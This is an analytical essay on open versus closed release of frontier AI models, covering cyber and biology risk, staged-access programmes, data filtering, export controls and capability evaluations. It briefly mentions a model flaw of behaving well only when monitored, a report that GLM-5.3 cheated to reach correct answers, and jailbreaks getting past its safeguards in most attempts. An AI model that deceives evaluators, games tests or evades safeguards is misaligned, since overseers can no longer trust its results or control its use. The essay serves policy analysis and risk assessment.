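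But open models also create dependence. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open models, an unrepaired flaw in one model can make many products fail together. The flaw might be a bias, a weakness to hostile inputs or an ability to behave well only when monitored. The developer cannot force anyone to install a correction. If 10,000 organisations use the model and 80 percent install the correction, 2,000 remain exposed, and the correction may show attackers what to look for. A closed provider avoids this problem if it finds the flaw and wants to fix it.

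An organisation that uses an open model can repair its own copy without waiting for the original developer, but many organisations lack the expertise. A hospital would probably be safest using a closed model and keeping an unrelated open one ready on its own or rented machines. This requires somebody to publish reasonably capable open models, but it does not require every developer to publish its best one.

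### Power in a few hands

Outsiders can test a closed model that a company sells, but not one that it keeps for itself. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mehta reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed software that can break certain types of encryption used to protect banking, communications and national security information.

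None of this shows that either company has misused a model. The worry is that a small group could abuse abilities that nobody else can match. Large abuses of power have usually needed many people, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist. A group with enough capable AI agents might need far fewer helpers. It could break into its opponents' systems before they knew such an attack was possible. If it used this advantage to take control of a government, the harm could last for decades. An insider who secretly used the company's own model could pose a similar danger on a smaller scale.

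Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing "mass concentration of power". She also thinks people should treat the technology as a public good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The argument about power applies even if the developers are not malicious, because nobody can be sure who will control them in ten years.

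The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy research institute, is concerned about less dramatic abuses. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it used an older, weaker model to answer requests that seemed risky. It usually told users about the switch, but not when it suspected them of using the answers for distillation. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible on 11 June. The company had good reasons to discourage distillation, but for two days some customers received answers from a weaker model without knowing it. They could not inspect the system to find out, whereas someone who runs a downloaded model knows which model is answering.

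Governments can abuse this kind of control too. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), and the company had publicly clashed with the government over military use of its models. The June order may have been a sincere response to a security problem, but the Stimson Center argues that officials could use the same powers to punish a company that displeases them. It also expects other countries to become wary of American models that Washington can withdraw at will, and to turn to Chinese ones.

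The Stimson Center would rather fund faster software repairs than ever tighter access restrictions, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, by $700 million for 2027. It concedes that Anthropic may have been right to restrict Mythos temporarily, but objects to making such restrictions a long-term policy. This is a weaker position than saying developers should publish their most dangerous models immediately.

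Openness also spreads power much less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that open weights are not a cure-all for a lack of democratic control or accountability. One reason for doubt is the cost of computing. A university with the 64 processors that Kimi K3 needs could run one copy, while a company with 64,000 could run a thousand. With the same weights, the company could search a thousand programs for flaws in the time the university took to search one. It could also train a better model and keep that one private.

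Some supporters of openness profit from it. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, agrees that a variety of models may reduce the concentration of power, but points out that the chip maker Nvidia benefits when many developers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. This interest does not make Nvidia's arguments wrong, but a world with many open models could still depend heavily on one hardware supplier.

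Releasing a model can show outsiders what it is capable of, so that they can prepare for its use against them. But even a company that publishes all its models has each of them to itself first, and one that publishes only its second-best model reveals little about its best. To learn about the strongest models, outsiders would need access to them inside the companies before any release.

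## The case for delayed or conditional release

A developer can also publish a model's weights later, or publish a version that lacks the most dangerous abilities. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that technical safeguards, new standards and better public preparation could make open weights safer. Tse and colleagues think developers should often ask which release channel suits a model, not whether to release it. On this view, the timing of a release and the content of the weights matter more than whether the developer is "open" or "closed".

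### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that anyone can permanently keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she points out that any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper to match, even as the best models get more expensive to train. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

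A government can keep track of the strongest models by watching a few huge computing clusters. But if it wants to stop everyone from getting AI help with an attack on the power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about anyone who owns a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that real nuclear controls were enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and that they still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

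Toner instead proposes using the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might help water and power companies change their security practices, build the newest models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as examples rather than expert advice, and many do not involve AI.

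Bernardi and colleagues sort measures against AI misuse by the point at which they interrupt the harm. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign government. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which reduces the number of attempts. It can train employees and require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, which reduces the chance of success. It can also keep false documents among the real ones, which makes a successful theft less damaging. These measures work whether the criminal's model is open or closed.

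Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep a new ability private for longer, and researchers can get better at predicting it, for example by testing how much current models help people with biological tasks. Better prediction doesn't require anyone to wait for a useful model.

### How long a head start has to be

A head start helps only if defences improve before attackers catch up. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining systems that a new model could break into every three months. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, a quarter of the systems are still vulnerable. If they get it after two weeks, about 90 percent are. Some equipment in hospitals and power stations is much harder to replace. If halving the number of vulnerable systems takes five years, a six-month head start leaves 93 percent of them open to attack.

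Delaying release does little to prevent a catastrophe unless defenders use the time to prepare. In the earlier invented example, release adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, or about 10 in 10,000 over ten years. Waiting six months without preparing reduces this to 9.5 in 10,000. If defenders use the six months to halve the added risk from then on, it falls to about 4.8 in 10,000.

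After a flaw is found, someone also has to write a repair, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and capable models can exploit that information very quickly. In a test reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw. Once attackers have a model like that, an organisation that takes a month to install repairs is in danger for almost the whole month.

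Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive at once, or critical systems could be very hard to improve. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end a head start without any new release. Bernardi and colleagues mention that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The number of months defenders have depends on the capability lag, which varies with the task.

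### Project Glasswing

In 2026, Anthropic made the most ambitious attempt to create a head start. On 7 April it announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview from general release and give it to organisations that could use it to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

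In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release theirs without safeguards.

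A small hospital or an independent researcher could not use Mythos Preview during these months. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best available tools, and the 200 with access were at most about 0.1 percent of that number. That share understates how many people the project protected, because one repair to a widely used program helps everyone who installs it. The project did much less for a company whose flaws are in software that only it uses.

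Anthropic then widened access in stages. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone but blocked it from cybersecurity tasks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the next stage, described in August in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not send it their own requests, such as asking for an exploit. This is a sensible compromise, but a list of flaws in a popular program would also be useful to an attacker, so Anthropic still has to check who is using the scans and on which code.

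On 6 October, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that security teams in general could apply to join. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 more than a month earlier.

### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme sorts users into three levels by how much the company knows about them, according to The Decoder. The public gets GPT-5.5 with the usual restrictions, verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, and a small group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the fewest restrictions and is meant for authorised attempts to break into a system.

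OpenAI illustrates the difference between the first two with a request for an exploit of a publicly known flaw. The ordinary model may refuse and instead offer a program that detects vulnerable machines. A verified defender gets a vulnerable test server and an exploit that works against it. Defenders often need to reproduce an attack before they can be sure that a repair stops it.

In May 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) quotes a source who considered the model roughly as capable as Mythos. These defenders also had to protect their accounts against theft. According to SecurityBrief UK, organisations could meet this condition by confirming that their login systems resist phishing.

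OpenAI's access scheme excludes people who cannot or will not prove their identity, and its top level excluded defenders whose employers did not count as critical. Toner accepts restrictions because they are temporary, but OpenAI's scheme has no planned end.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, and give selected security partners access in controlled environments. Axios also reports that Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for flaws.

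The delay restricted less than this suggests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, lists subscriptions to the model from $18 a month. Z.ai also published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash in the meantime. For those two weeks the company still had the safeguard of monitoring customers and closing their accounts, but it was not reserving the model's abilities for defenders. The delay mainly excluded people who wanted to run or study the full-size model on their own machines.

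Z.ai's two-week delay between announcement and release makes more sense as a last check on the model than as a head start for defenders. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but it is far too short for defenders to repair much software, given that Anthropic thought securing the world's systems might take years. The delay was not unusual either. According to Lawfare, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, so Z.ai waited only about three days longer.

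### The advantage for large firms

Supporters of open weights object that a head start mostly benefits companies that are already powerful. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Glasswing partly supports this objection. Its first partners included large security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Anthropic later began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products. A start-up selling a competing product without access to the model is at a disadvantage.

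To help people with less money, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits in August for organisations that secure open-source software. The credits pay for using the model, but Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. Models can write many of the repairs, but people still have to review them, and volunteer maintainers may not have the time.

The objection is a good reason to widen access quickly and to publish the rules for getting it. It is a weaker reason to give everyone the weights at once, because a small company without a security team could do little with them. If those with early access fix software that the small company already runs, the company may gain more from the delay than from a model it has no staff to operate.

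### Why open release needs an earlier warning

In their 2026 framework, Concordia AI and Z.ai ask how dangerous a model may become before its developer should stop treating open release as routine. Tse and colleagues base the answer on four dimensions:

- the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and under what rules and oversight;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with as much money and expertise as a developer;
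- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do without safeguards, especially the steps that attackers could not otherwise manage;
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, once defences have improved, which is the reasoning behind a head start.

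Open release makes the first three dimensions worse at the same time. The developer loses oversight, every kind of attacker gets the model at once, and the abilities that matter are those a skilled attacker could bring out through fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues therefore want warnings to come at a lower level of ability for open release than for a hosted model.

Advocates of delayed or conditional release acknowledge that published weights can also increase resilience by letting defenders build their own tools. This reduces the overall risk only if those defences spread faster than improved models reach attackers.

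The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model if altered versions of it would also be acceptably safe. A yellow model calls for a restricted or gradual release, such as to vetted researchers first or through a hosted service while testing continues. The developer should suspend the release of a red model. The zones are useful, but the framework has no formula for combining the four dimensions and recommends an overall judgement instead. Tse and colleagues expect developers with different tolerance for risk to reach different conclusions about the same model. The unilateralist's curse therefore remains, because the developer most tolerant of risk will still publish first.

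The paper that proposes the framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release and says Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The source is Z.ai's own statement of 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out. The paper does not report the evaluation results or which zone the model belonged to, so outsiders cannot check whether Z.ai, one of the framework's authors, would have passed the framework's test.

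### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A delay is temporary, but a developer can also make a lasting change to what it publishes. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others, which produced the filtered models described earlier. The team trained some models on ordinary text and others on text without material about biological threats. To save money, they first searched for suspicious terms, then ran a slower classifier only on the documents the search had flagged.

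The filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models that the team had tried to make safe after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But Casper and colleagues note that the filter also removed many harmless documents, and that larger models might need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. A developer may also discover a mistake in its filter only at the end of a long and expensive training run, and then have to start again.

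Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole area of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as producing abusive language. OpenAI researchers found that one attempt to filter gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers often do not publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to say why some attempts fail.

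The main alternative is unlearning, which removes knowledge after training. It has proved fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored the supposedly deleted knowledge. They also describe a newer idea, training a model so that certain abilities sit in separate modules that the developer can leave out of the public version. So far, researchers have shown this only in small models.

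Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specialised facts about particular pathogens and laboratory methods. A model trained without them can still write good software or translate a letter. Hacking depends much more on general skill. Finding or repairing a flaw in a program requires understanding what the code does and where it could go wrong. No one has shown how to remove the ability to find flaws while keeping the ability to repair them, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

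Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further on tasks in simulated environments. The model's score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for real software, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent, more than Z.ai intended. Filtering the original training text could not have prevented the model from learning through this practice. A developer can leave hacking tasks out of the later training, but a model that practises enough difficult programming may still become good at hacking.

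Filtering also makes a model less useful to defenders. A model without knowledge of viruses can't help a scientist develop a treatment, as Bernardi and colleagues point out. One solution is to publish a filtered model and give vetted scientists access to an unfiltered one. This would bring back the problem of deciding whom to trust, but only for work that needs the filtered knowledge.

### Rules that stop at the border

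A delay lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable model, and that developer may be in another country. In June, for example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its best models. An article in Lawfare argues that events like this disprove the idea that the United States can stay ahead by denying its models to rivals. It also rejects the common argument that the United States should not regulate AI at home because China will not.

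American export law was not designed for published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the export of some model weights, but the rule excluded open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the legal basis for the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic is doubtful. The department seems to have treated foreigners' potential access to controlled information through the models as an export, even though potential access is not enough under its own guidance.

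A new law could cover open weights, but developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which Just Security says would destroy the core of open access. The law would also do little about misuse inside the country. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down open-weight development in America would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. These are strong arguments against a ban, but they matter less for a delay of a few months, since a university is unlikely to rebuild its software around a different model just because the next version of its usual one is late.

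In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one possible chokepoint. Toner thinks restrictions on chip exports could limit how many developers can train leading models, because the clusters required may contain hundreds of thousands of processors. The same restrictions would not stop someone from running a published model on eight processors in a basement.

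In the summer of 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions over Chinese open models were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Tech Policy Press agreed that banning open models was a terrible idea, but argued that this did not justify exempting their developers from a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. A government could impose such a duty on its own developers without restricting downloads from abroad, but the duty would not bind a foreign company that publishes a more dangerous model.

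A longer head start would therefore require the developers with the most capable models, or their governments, to agree on which test results should delay a release and for how long. The agreement would not have to stop anyone from catching up later. In late 2026 the developers who mattered most for this were in the United States and China. An agreement among so few is conceivable, but competition gives each developer a reason to publish before the others.

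## How much a downloadable model adds to what attackers already have

To agree on when to delay a release, developers would need tests that measure how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Most existing tests measure what the model can do on its own. Computer security has many tests of this kind, and open-weight models improved on them very quickly during 2026. In biology, the most direct evidence is a laboratory trial in which beginners gained little from the models of mid-2025.

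### Attacks on a simulated network

In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, with older closed models. The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally require ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

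The second test, called The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was not among the best at hacking even when new.

AISI therefore put the capability lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no active defenders or defensive software, there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the attacker starts with access to the network. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

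Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out that same month. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

One success in ten runs is weak evidence about reliability, since the true rate could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. But an unreliable model can still be useful to a criminal who does not care which company they rob. If the true rate is one in ten, someone who attacks 22 similar networks has a 90 percent chance of at least one complete success.

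AISI later built three harder networks with stronger security measures. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the newer Kimi model did about as well on them as Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same while public models had become more skilled.

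These comparisons can understate what a release adds. CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' usual filters when testing them alongside Kimi K3, to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers cannot do that. For people the filters stop, an open-weight model may be the most capable hacking tool available, even if it is months behind the American models. Someone who can reliably get past the filters gains much less from the release.

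### Turning a flaw into an attack

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills and argues that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview, which found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

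AI models improved much more abruptly at building exploits than at finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit building, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. A downloadable model with similar skill would therefore add more to an attacker's ability to exploit flaws than to find them.

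The most widely used test of this skill in 2026 was ExploitBench. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. An automatic checker runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points, with full marks if the attacker can run any code inside V8.

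CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used this test. Japan's AI safety institute also used it, and 日本時事新聞 reported the results in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures. The table shows scores as a percentage of available points.

| Model | Weights | CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
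|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 21 to 24 | 21 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 32 | | |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38 | 33 | |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41 | | |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 57 | | |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Open | about 61 | 52 | 54 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Closed | | | 78 |

The evaluators' scores differ by several points, but in every case GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2, which came out less than three months earlier. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, so its figure for GLM-5.3 may not be comparable with its earlier figures and does not show that the model is better than Mythos Preview. Z.ai's model card describes a similar method, which counted every point the model won in any of three attempts at a task. Japan's institute allowed one attempt.

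In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the highest stage on 8 of the 41 flaws, and in 7 of those it could run code of its choice. Opus 4.8 reached that stage once and GLM-5.2 never did. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on 20 on average. The Japanese institute had reported at the start of October that advanced exploit building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, but it had to revise that assessment within the month.

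These results fit Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, depending on the method, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. As a competitor, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison, but an earlier CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, supports its view of GLM-5.3's ability. CAISI ranked it as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

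Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. It moved between machines, repaired its own tools and extracted the target data. Even if it had completed those three on every attempt, its success rate would have been 23 percent. Epoch AI lists 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark, so GLM-5.3 was probably behind both if the scenarios were the same.

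Some tests separate the models less clearly. Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym, where a model gets a description of an old flaw and has to make the program crash. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, meaning the best models all score near the achievable maximum, so a narrow lead is weak evidence of greater ability. General comparisons can also hide differences between models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at long tasks with tools, but in CAISI's testing on ExploitBench it got only a little over half the score of either.

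### What an attack costs to run

Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI calculated the price of one full-length run on its simulated network, in which a model may process 100 million tokens. It used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ.

| Model | One network run | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
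| Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The price comparisons between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, and between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on these tasks. The lower price matters less for the network attack, where V4-Pro did not get as far, because more runs don't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step.

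Exploits are cheap too. Japan's institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679. Seven of the resulting exploits could run any code, which works out to about $97 each. A professional would charge far more for a few days' work, although these flaws were already known and fixed.

Those are prices for a hosted service, whose operator can see the requests. An attacker who wants privacy has to run the model themselves. GLM-5.3 also fits on the eight processors in Saxe's estimate if it is stored at one byte per weight, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. The processors would cost about $800 a day at Lambert's price of about $100 a day each. The Japanese test took 74 hours in total, so running its tasks one after another would cost about $2,500, and running several at once would cost less. Running the model privately could therefore cost up to about four times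 as much as using the hosted service.

### Tuning a model for harm before release

The tests above mostly used models as their developers published them. CAISI did not remove the refusals trained into GLM-5.2, and Irregular used the official version of GLM-5.3. But an attacker can train a model further, and OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss was the first large test of what that might achieve.

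*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a test of how dangerous gpt-oss could become, using a method OpenAI called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model by trial and error on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For computer security, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The tuned versions still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its high-risk threshold in both fields. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

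gpt-oss was not always far behind o3, OpenAI's leading closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that it trailed by just 1.2 percentage points on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 scored about the same, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A model that almost matches experts on these questions could still be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory, but its test score offers little reassurance.

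OpenAI's conclusion does not carry over to the open-weight models of 2026. It rested partly on a comparison with o3, but newer open-weight models match closed ones released about a year after o3, at least in computer security. It also rested on a comparison with other open-weight models, and that baseline rises with each release. OpenAI's method is still sound and is more useful now than in 2025. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through further training alone. A well-funded attacker could try the same with GLM-5.3, so tests of the published version may understate what the model can do.

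### Beginners in a biology laboratory

A test of human uplift compares people who have a model with people who do the same work without it. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic code.

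Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) finished the core set of tasks. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant. In a further analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

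The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. By a rough calculation, its result is hard to reconcile with AI raising the completion rate by more than about 6 percentage points. The models of mid-2025 fell far short of the scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. But the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, that would have been twice as many as in the other group, and the difference would still not have been significant. Doubling the number of people who can make a virus would matter a great deal for the risk of a catastrophe.

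Newer models know more, but the evidence about them is less direct. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 91.4 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while Mythos Preview, a closed model, scored 92.9 percent. The gap between them was much smaller on these questions than in exploit building. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so this result measures the model's willingness to help rather than the usefulness of its help.

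Anthropic's judgement of its own models has also become less reassuring. Zhang quotes its February 2026 statement that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The statement concerns governments with laboratories and staff, not beginners, and is not evidence that the model would help them. It is still a reason not to treat a trial of weaker models as proof that newer ones are safe.

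### Why test scores and uplift can diverge

A model can do very well on a test and still add little for an attacker, because the test supplies things a real attacker has to find. ExploitBench names the flaw and includes the fix. The Last Ones starts inside a vulnerable network with an attack path built in. Outside the test, a real attacker has to choose a victim, get in, avoid notice and turn the access into money. Chrome also confines V8 in a sandbox that keeps harmful code away from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who controls V8 still has to break out of the sandbox.

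If a criminal group spends 200 hours on each extortion, 20 of them writing exploits, a model that writes the exploits instantly saves only 10 percent of the group's time. A model that halved the time each task takes would allow twice as many attacks. Saxe expects this second kind of effect. He thinks no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. A test of a single skill would miss most of that combined effect.

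A benchmark also does not measure marginal risk, because it has no comparison group. An uplift trial includes a group without the model, which shows what people can already do.

A model's memory of its training data can inflate its test scores. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model reconstructed the original code from memory in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, which made the changes easier to spot. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw in a company's private code would not get that help. The flaws in ExploitBench were public, so a model may have learned about some of them in training.

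Evaluations can just as easily understate what a model can do. On the first attempt by Japan's institute, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor. According to the logs, it never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, which mainly affected whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. If the institute had stopped after the first result, it would have reported that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless. Attackers can change the settings too, and they have more time than most evaluators. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute warned against taking a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability.

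### Which attackers gain most

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they can spend. A model can supply much of the first two. Agents can also replace some colleagues, which reduces the need for organisation. But a model does not provide a laboratory or money, and it does not make an impatient attacker willing to spend two years on an attack.

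The minimum skill a novice needs has probably fallen most for attacks on small, badly defended networks. Kimi K3 could occasionally complete work that would take an expert 20 hours, and later models are better. But no novice operated the model in these tests, so the results do not show how much time or skill it would save one. A novice also has to gain initial access to a network, notice when the agent has gone wrong and avoid arrest. Running the largest models privately is too expensive for many novices, although a paid service or a smaller model may be enough. In biology, the minimum skill a novice needs had hardly fallen by mid-2025, because the practical work remained too hard.

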